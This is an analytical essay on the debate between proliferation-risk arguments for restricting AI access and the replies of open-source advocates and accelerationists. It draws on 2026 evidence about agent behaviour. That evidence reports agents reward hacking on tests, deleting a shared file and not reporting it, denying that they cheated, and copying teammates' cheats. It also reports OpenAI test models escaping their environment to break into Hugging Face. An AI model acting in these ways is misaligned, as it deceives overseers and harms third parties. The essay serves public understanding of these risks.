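# Why open-source advocates and accelerationists reject the argument that widespread AI leads to rogue AI

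## The proliferation argument and the people who reject it

The proliferation argument is a case for limiting who may hold the most capable AI systems. Its defenders reason that if enough people hold powerful AI, at least one of them will eventually produce a destructive rogue AI, meaning a system that acts autonomously and harmfully outside human control, whether through its own error or because someone set it to do harm. Many people in the technology industry disagree, most prominently the investor Marc Andreessen, his venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

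As a list of steps, the argument runs:

1. AI capability gets cheaper and spreads to more people.
2. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can take it back, and users can strip out its safeguards.
3. Among many holders, some will be malicious and others careless.
4. One success may be enough for a catastrophe.
5. Therefore someone has to restrict access before a dangerous model gets out.

### Where the argument comes from

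The oldest version of the argument uses nuclear weapons as its example, not AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which Bostrom puts down to luck. In his imagined world, many cities are destroyed because some people use the device out of hatred or delusion, or just to see what happens. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

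The more damage a single act can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. Most cities probably survive if the group makes one small, bulky nuclear device, but civilisation is probably gone within a few years if it makes a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. The claim that one success may be enough therefore depends on how much damage the worst single incident could do, and whether software can cause that much is a separate question. Bostrom calls his hypothesis open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

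Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, applied the reasoning to AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023). He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so engineers could in principle build human-level intelligence. A computer at that level would then surpass people, since it can copy itself across machines and pool what the copies learn. Bengio calls such a system "potentially rogue" if it pursues goals that do not strictly include human well-being. He argues that once the recipe is public, "one or a few genocidal humans" are enough to create a rogue AI. He contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region.

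People could also create a rogue AI by accident. A military that wants an agent for cyberwar, or a company fighting for market share, may give a system more autonomy to make it stronger, and the system may then choose harmful subgoals. In one of Bengio's examples, someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that decimates the human population. He was clear that the systems of 2023 could not do such things. His essay makes a better case that someone could build a rogue AI than that the rogue AI would succeed. Bengio says little about what defenders' AI systems would be doing in the meantime, and much of the critics' case is about this.

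The defenders also disagree about the remedy, so one can accept the first four steps of the argument and still reject the fifth. As a start, Bengio proposed banning autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, through national law and international treaties. Bostrom thinks that restricting access works well against some threats but not at all against those whose ingredients are already everywhere. His general solution is for states to watch everyone closely enough to stop a mass killing while it is being prepared, combined with strong global governance. He acknowledges that he largely sets aside the drawbacks of both. Bengio considers a worldwide surveillance state and rejects it because he expects that such a government would focus on staying in power. Responding to an early draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018)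 doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

### Open weights and closed models

The proliferation argument depends heavily on how developers release their models, because restrictions on access mean little once a model is on other people's computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run or modify the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives outsiders access through a service it can monitor or cut off. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code. Licences offer little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point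 out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough recent account of open weights and makes no policy recommendation. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer cannot make people who already have the old version install a fix. Users can retrain a model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and no provider sees what they do with it afterwards. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes.

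Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If they are right, in about a year anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's closed models and remove its safeguards. But training a leading model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so capability spreads through a few well-funded developers who choose to publish their models, rather than through amateurs training their own. A regulator would therefore have only a small number of developers to monitor.

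The same report contains evidence on the other side. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than defences that developers add later. OpenAI retrained its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, as an attacker might, and reported that they still fell short of its high-capability thresholds. Some researchers would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This test is sensible for one release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it can mislead over a long series, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

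### The arithmetic of many holders

A short formula explains why the number of holders worries people so much. Suppose each holder has probability p of causing a disaster over some period. A single holder avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, and N independent holders all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1 in 10,000 and N at 10,000, that comes to about 63%. The table varies both numbers.

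| Holders (N) | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, which combines the chances that a holder tries to do harm or does it by accident, that the AI is capable of it, and that nobody stops it. Bostrom makes the same argument without figures by appealing to the law of large numbers. If any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction, a large enough group will contain some who do.

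The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that each holder's risk is independent of the others'. Real holders share models, suppliers and defences. In the extreme case, if 10,000 people run the same model and it is either disastrous for all of them or harmless for all of them, the chance of at least one disaster drops from 63% to 1 in 10,000. However, there would then be 10,000 disasters rather than one.

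The more important assumption is that defence does not lower p as AI spreads. For small p, the overall risk depends almost entirely on N × p. If the number of holders grows tenfold while each becomes a tenth as likely to succeed, the risk stays about the same. If each instead becomes a hundredth as likely, a 63% risk falls to 9.5%. Modest improvements help much less when there are many holders. With 100,000 holders and p at 1 in 10,000, halving p still leaves a risk of over 99%.

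Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how many of them it would take for a given technology to cause catastrophe, and halving is only about a third of a power of ten. So for the critics to be right, defence must have a large effect and keep pace with the spread of AI.

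### What the critics were answering in 2023

The dispute turned political in the spring of 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that developers should need a licence from a government agency to build or release the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. To the critics, established companies asking for licences looked like regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it was supposed to restrain.

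On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which developers had to report a model to the government. The threshold was 10^26 operations. Developers did not need permission to train models above it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues record.

The proposals differ greatly in severity, and the critics did not always answer the mildest one. Andreessen's June 2023 essay on a16z's website criticised people who would go as far as airstrikes on data centres, a position much easier to argue against than a reporting rule.

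### Open-source advocates and accelerationists

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and cofounded Netscape before he and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. Horowitz, who had run software companies, has joined him in defending the firm's position on technology. Martin Casado, a computer scientist who cofounded the networking company Nicira, is a general partner at a16z and argues mostly from the history of software and computer security. Ng taught machine learning at Stanford, helped start the Google Brain research team and cofounded the online teaching company Coursera. He submitted his objections to the Senate in a written statement later in 2023. a16z invests in AI companies that licensing would burden. This financial interest is a reason to check the firm's factual claims, but it doesn't refute them.

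These critics have different reasons. Open-source advocates such as Ng argue that if a model's weights are public, thousands of outsiders can test it and find its flaws, and no small group of companies controls what everyone else may build. Bengio and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that open release brings in more people to look for flaws, which makes finding them more likely but not certain.

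Accelerationists want AI developed and spread as fast as possible, and they argue that delay causes deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He posted the manifesto on 16 October, eight days before he was due at a Senate forum on AI (Axios, *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, 2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and other causes, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been held back "a form of murder". He also attacks the precautionary principle, which holds that a technology should be held back until its safety is clear. He says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power and would have blocked nearly all progress since fire. Horowitz and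 Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about the manifesto the same month in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

The manifesto borrows from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that pseudonymous writers launched in 2022. Its followers generally consider extinction risk from AI negligible, and trust competition among many AI systems more than governments to handle any risk that exists. Andreessen lists two of the movement's anonymous accounts among his "patron saints", and 404 Media noted that he included the label in his Twitter handle. He differs from those members who are relaxed about machines succeeding humanity, insisting that machines work for us and always will.

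The claim that delaying AI leads to deaths deserves to be taken seriously, because people who argue for precaution often forget that restrictions might also cause deaths. But it cannot settle the matter alone, because whether a delay is justified depends on the probability of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 600,000 deaths. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a year's delay that reduced that chance by a tenth would save 800,000 lives, more than would be lost by waiting. For someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, the same delay saves about one life and is indefensible.

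The claim is also about speed rather than openness, since a closed model could find a cure as quickly as an open one. Bengio holds that governments could slow the dangerous directions in AI research and leave medical and climate research alone. Accelerationists have to deny that the two can be separated so neatly.

Critics make three replies to the proliferation argument itself. The first is that a destructive autonomous AI is implausible, so p is at or near zero however many people hold the technology. The second is that defenders equipped with AI will contain bad actors, so p falls as N grows. The third is that restricting access would either fail to keep N down or succeed only by handing power to a few companies and governments.

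## The claim that a destructive autonomous AI is implausible

If no AI could turn destructive, it would not matter how many people had one. In an essay that a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution primed animals, including humans, to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code running on computers that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and that it has no motive to attack anyone.

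Andreessen said more about evolution a few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether chimpanzees might once have reassured each other about humans the way Andreessen was reassuring people about AI. Andreessen thought the comparison failed because chimpanzees and humans both evolved and AI did not. He argued that evolution works through conflict and so leaves living things "wired for combat", whereas a machine has only what people design into it.

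Intelligence does not automatically bring a desire to dominate, and anyone who reasons from chimpanzees to AI has to explain where the desire would come from. But developers shape a language model's behaviour by rewarding some results over others in training, rather than designing it line by line. The model acquires whatever tendencies earned the reward, including some that nobody intended. Training could therefore produce goal-directed behaviour, as evolution has.

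Andreessen summed up his case by saying that AI "doesn't have goals" and doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, mocked the number of questionable assumptions in that sentence and complained that Andreessen offered nothing else on the issue. The complaint is unfair, since his essay also contains the argument about evolution, but the sentence is weak because it assumes that only living things can pursue goals. A chess program isn't alive, but it still works towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries, and it makes no difference to the opponent whether the program "wants" to win.

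Calling AI "just math" has the same problem, because a missile's guidance system is also math and code. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, objected to the phrase as a reason not to regulate AI, though he also saw no immediate danger from it. Andreessen has kept the description, and *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses why AI is best understood as code. By April 2026, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he also argued that a world of eight billion people is too messy to change as fast as utopians and doomers expect. This argument is easier to defend, but it only supports the view that a rogue AI would come later than doomers expect.

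### Goals that come from people

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay on a16z's site goes through five risks of AI. He dismisses the first, that AI will kill people of its own accord, and accepts only the fifth, that bad people will use AI. He says there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, and he thinks trying to ban something as common as maths and code would be futile.

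Andreessen treats the two risks separately, but the proliferation argument combines them. If someone tells a capable autonomous agent to kill as many people as it can, the agent needs no evolved drives or wants of its own, because a person has supplied the goal. Andreessen's reassurance that people control AI doesn't help here, since this person wants the agent to obey. The category-error argument therefore covers only some of the ways a rogue AI could arise. The others depend on whether the agent is capable enough and whether anybody stops it.

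In the standard example of an AI causing a catastrophe by accident, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The example depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Andreessen told Stratechery that the thesis is a fallacy. He argued that an AI clever enough to get round every control, make its own chips and manipulate people would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. He added that language models can already reason well about morality.

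Thompson suggested that Andreessen's own position had the same structure, since it also separates intelligence from motive by describing an AI that is brilliant but has no will. This seems right, because if intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, there is no obvious reason why it should produce good judgment about what to aim for. A model that argues well about ethics has shown that it can identify what people consider right, but this doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly.

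### Whether anyone can test the fear

Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. In the essay for a16z, he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. He says the only reply he gets is that he can't prove it won't happen.

These were fair questions in 2023, when much of the literature consisted of thought experiments. But they apply to Andreessen too, and Thompson put them to him. He first answered that AI systems already existed and weren't "declaring themselves emperor of earth". When Thompson later asked in the Stratechery interview what would change his mind, Andreessen said an AI that began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him.

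A murder by an AI would be a late warning sign. A useful test has to detect milder behavior earlier. For example, it could measure whether agents break explicit rules to reach a goal, and whether they do so less as developers improve them. By 2026, several groups of researchers had measured both.

### Ng's one in ten million

Andrew Ng is as sceptical as Andreessen but bases his argument on probability estimates. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told senators that he could not see "any plausible path" from AI to human extinction. He accepts that he can't prove it impossible, just as he can't prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract hostile aliens. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he also says that people tend to overestimate the chance of disasters they can picture. So he breaks the disaster into steps, estimates the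 probability of each and multiplies them, rather than asking people how worried they are.

His scenario covers the next hundred years and has three steps:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. His example, like Bengio's, is an AI that removes humans to protect the climate. Ng puts this below 0.1%, because current systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
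- The other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He puts this below 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating the people who control them. He puts this below 1% too.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, humanity would last about a billion years before this cause ended it.

Ng offers the calculation only to illustrate the method. He acknowledges that his assumptions are debatable, including that the AI responsible would be one of the top systems, and he asks Congress to fund agencies that could estimate the risk properly. He still believes the risk is "vanishingly small".

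The method is good because it shows which step a disagreement is about and makes the estimate easy to vary. The first row of this table has Ng's ceilings, and the other rows change one or two of them.

| Scenario | Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Gains the means | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Other systems share the fault | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 200,000 |
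| Someone orders the harm | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Someone orders it, using a weaker system | 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 1 million |

The third row matters most for the proliferation argument. If a person gives the order, the AI doesn't have to go wrong first, so the first factor becomes 1 and the risk per attempt is a thousand times Ng's figure. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the formula for many holders gives a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds. Bostrom guesses that 8,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could. If every one of them had a top system and tried once, the chance would be about 55%.

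But the attempts would not be independent, because the attackers would share models and face the same defenders. Suppose Ng's 1% for the second step means a 1% chance that the world's defences stop no one and a 99% chance that they stop everyone. Then the overall risk can't exceed 1%, even with a million attempts. If the third step also either succeeds for everyone or fails for everyone, the risk stays at 0.01% however many attempts there are. So the same numbers give 63%, 1% or 0.01%, depending only on how correlated the attempts are. Nobody knows which figure is closest, though it is hard to believe that defences would stop either every attacker or none.

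There are other reasons to think 63% is too high. Ng's figures are upper limits, so the 63% calculated from them is also an upper limit. Few would-be destroyers would have one of the world's top systems. With a weaker system, 10,000 independent attempts give a 1% risk, as the last row of the table shows.

Someone can agree with Ng about extinction and still be alarmed about proliferation. Ng is estimating the chance that every human dies, which he says would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable. An attack that killed a hundred million people would fall far short of that, but it is the kind of catastrophe people fear from proliferation. If the means for it were ten times as easy to get, each ordered attempt would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

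### How agents behaved in 2026

In 2023, Andreessen said that AI has no goals and that people control it, and Ng said that AI systems know what people want from them. These claims about AI behaviour are now much easier to check, because developers have turned language models into agents that work through long tasks on their own.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan classifies this under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did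 not report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

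The figures are rough because there are so few scenarios. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although Faisal notes that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Some of these results support Andreessen. He told Stratechery that engineers build something, test it, find the risks and contain them, and the two companies at the top of the table seem to be doing that. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. But not every developer has managed this. The open-weight models, which matter most for proliferation, did worse than the best closed models. Two closed models did worse than the open-weight ones, so keeping the weights private does not guarantee good behaviour.

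Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 computer security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which specified what was prohibited and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found in July that all five leading models it tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported in August that agents in a UK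 evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no goals, at least in the sense that matters for safety. The agents had no evolved drives, yet they pursued an outcome by means that their instructions prohibited. The results also weaken Ng's reason for making his first factor so small, because a system may know what people want and still do something else.

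His second factor relies on other AI systems to raise the alarm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents heard that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate get away with a cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Copying a shortcut is very different from joining an attack on humanity, and a dedicated monitoring system might do much better than a teammate. But agents clearly pick up bad behaviour from each other, so 1% looks like an optimistic estimate of the chance that every other system fails at once.

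The agents in these tests were trying to get a passing score and had no chance to do mass harm, so the results have no bearing on Ng's third factor. Outside the laboratory, most of the damage that people report is small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model rated the severity of 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, so severe incidents must be a far smaller share of all use.

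Some evidence suggests that small misbehaviour can lead to worse. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Nobody has yet shown how far this goes, or at what rate of cheating a model becomes dangerous. Andreessen's question about the danger zone is therefore still open, though his toaster comparison has turned out to be a poor one.

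### Electric motors and AI models

Ng argues from his view of the risk that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He compares AI to the electric motor, a technology whose applications include blenders and electric cars. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons lab or an armed drone. He therefore thinks it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors. In his view, a rule based on the amount of computation used to train a model, like the one in the 2023 executive order, is mistaken for the same reason as a limit on horsepower.

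Ng is right that a model's size is a poor predictor of how it behaves. Google sells its Flash models as smaller and cheaper, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the flagship models in Gray Swan's tests. Size is a better predictor of how much a model can do, and Ng concedes that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones.

The comparison works less well for agents. A motor does nothing until a manufacturer builds it into a product, and regulators can regulate that manufacturer. Anyone can turn a general-purpose agent to a new application by typing an instruction. If a private person downloads a model and tells it to do harm, the only company involved is the one that released the model, and Ng's rule does not regulate the model. A ban on the harmful use would still apply, but it would not deter someone who is ready to commit mass murder.

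Under Ng's definition, an AI system that a company is still testing in its own data centre is a technology and not yet an application. Yet the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. A motor, Ng's example of a technology, cannot attack another company during a test.

Ng would also set stricter rules for applications with more users, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face heavier duties than a research project with 100. This makes sense for misinformation, where the harm grows with the audience, but less sense for a destructive agent, which needs only one user to do harm.

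## The claim that defenders with AI will stop bad actors

A single malicious user matters much less if somebody can stop them in time, and Andreessen expects existing law and defenders equipped with AI to do that. In his essay for a16z, he points out that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is still legal. He would rather prevent these crimes than prosecute them afterwards, and argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous when bad people use it also make it a powerful tool for the people whose job is to stop them.

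The offence-defence balance is whether a capability available to everyone helps attackers or defenders more. A crowbar, for example, is more useful to a burglar than to a householder. Andreessen assumes that AI favours defenders. His one worked example is fake video, which people could counter by using cryptographic signatures to prove that a recording is real. But the balance may well differ between fields, so success against fake videos would be weak evidence about viruses.

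Ng argues that defenders are likely to win in cybersecurity because, if AI makes flaws in software easier to find, the people who maintain the software can find them too, and a flaw they repair is closed to every attacker at once. He concedes one realistic danger, that a hostile state could use advanced AI against a regional bank that has nothing comparable. He proposes investing in AI defences and having the government spread good security practice. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told the same Senate forum that thousands or even millions of people search open-source code for flaws, while flaws in closed software can stay hidden for a long time.

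By July 2026, open-source advocates had shifted their emphasis to parity between attackers and defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that a16z signed, said that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. The letter acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

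Besides access to good models, defenders need some time with a model before attackers get it. They have to install fixes as well as find flaws. And because attackers can choose their victims, somebody has to protect the organisations that can't protect themselves.

### Source code and model weights

Casado's argument carries over less well from software to AI models than he suggests. A programmer can read source code to follow what the program will do, find a faulty line and propose a correction. A model's weights are numbers, and no line among them makes the model refuse a request or cheat on a test. Anyone who downloads the weights can run experiments on the model, retrain it and study its internal activity, which is useful and often impossible with a closed model. But people would learn almost nothing from reading the weights, however many of them tried. The training data might explain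 more, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Casado answered this by telling senators that people call AI models black boxes because nobody can explain their conclusions, but that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". That was false in 2023 and still is. Developers have to infer a model's abilities from tests because they can't read them off its weights. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes Krueger and gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. Even after extensive testing, Anthropic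 could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

This does not undermine Ng's main point, because he is writing about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, where the code is readable. He also expects open release to make AI itself safe, and that claim has the same weakness as Casado's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

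In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, and the company used AI to defend itself. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack.

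An AI system that screens Hugging Face's security records flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

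Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could hack with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They cheated for much the same reason as the agents in Gray Swan's tests, but the result was far more serious. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common.

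This case strongly supports the open-source advocates' argument. The attacking models belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed, and the defenders caught them with AI, using the open-weight GLM-5.2 when closed models were no help. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models it was investigating, so defenders may not need equally capable models for every task. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, went further and said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, and one success is weak evidence for Delangue's claim.

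The agents did get in, however, and they had a weekend inside a company with unusual expertise in AI. They were looking for test answers, but agents trying to destroy data would have had just as long. Hugging Face wrote that its trouble with the closed models is "not an argument against safety measures" on them. Vetting defenders and giving them special access would also address that trouble, without requiring open weights. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack, and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic has three tiers of access. But vetting only helps organisations that applied before an attack. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

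### How long defenders keep their lead

If defenders get a strong model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers know about them. This lead now comes mostly from the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is much shorter than the year that Bengio and colleagues gave as an upper limit.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most careful measurement of the gap in hacking ability, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute published it in July 2026. On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed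 model nearly seven months older. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, though the two groups measured it differently. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind as of 3 December.

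Defenders have this lead only because the best models are closed. If every developer published its weights on the day it finished a model, attackers would have "comparable capabilities" from the start, and defenders would have no lead. A developer can preserve the lead by giving a model to defenders first and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it initially offered only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even this approach restricts access for a short time, so anyone who relies on the defenders' head start has already accepted a mild version of what the proliferation argument recommends.

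A few months may also be too short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with no human help and their safeguards off. Unlike the earlier network, this one has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never broke in. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model this capable during 2027. But the institute cautioned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the largest recent jumps.

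### Finding flaws and fixing them

Ng assumes that defenders repair the flaws they find, but repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected partners Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it finds in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger, 217 of them labeled "fixed".

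The share of flaws fixed is better measured against those that Anthropic has reported to the software's maintainers, because nobody has yet confirmed most of the findings. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) lists 4,866 reported flaws alongside the 217 fixes, so maintainers have fixed about 4%.

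Even this leaves out a lot of defensive work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without recording them in the ledger. The trend is still discouraging for volunteers who maintain open code. Between early September and early November, the ledger grew by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Fixes can also help attackers. Once developers publish a correction to open code, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, while users who haven't updated remain exposed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this in the Firefox browser. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking under two days and about $1,000 of computing each time, although the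 researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in all, including setup and early tests. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about as much again and failed. Ament and colleagues take no position on the overall balance between attack and defence, but they suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them. This is a problem for Casado because it means that open code is sometimes safer with some secrecy.

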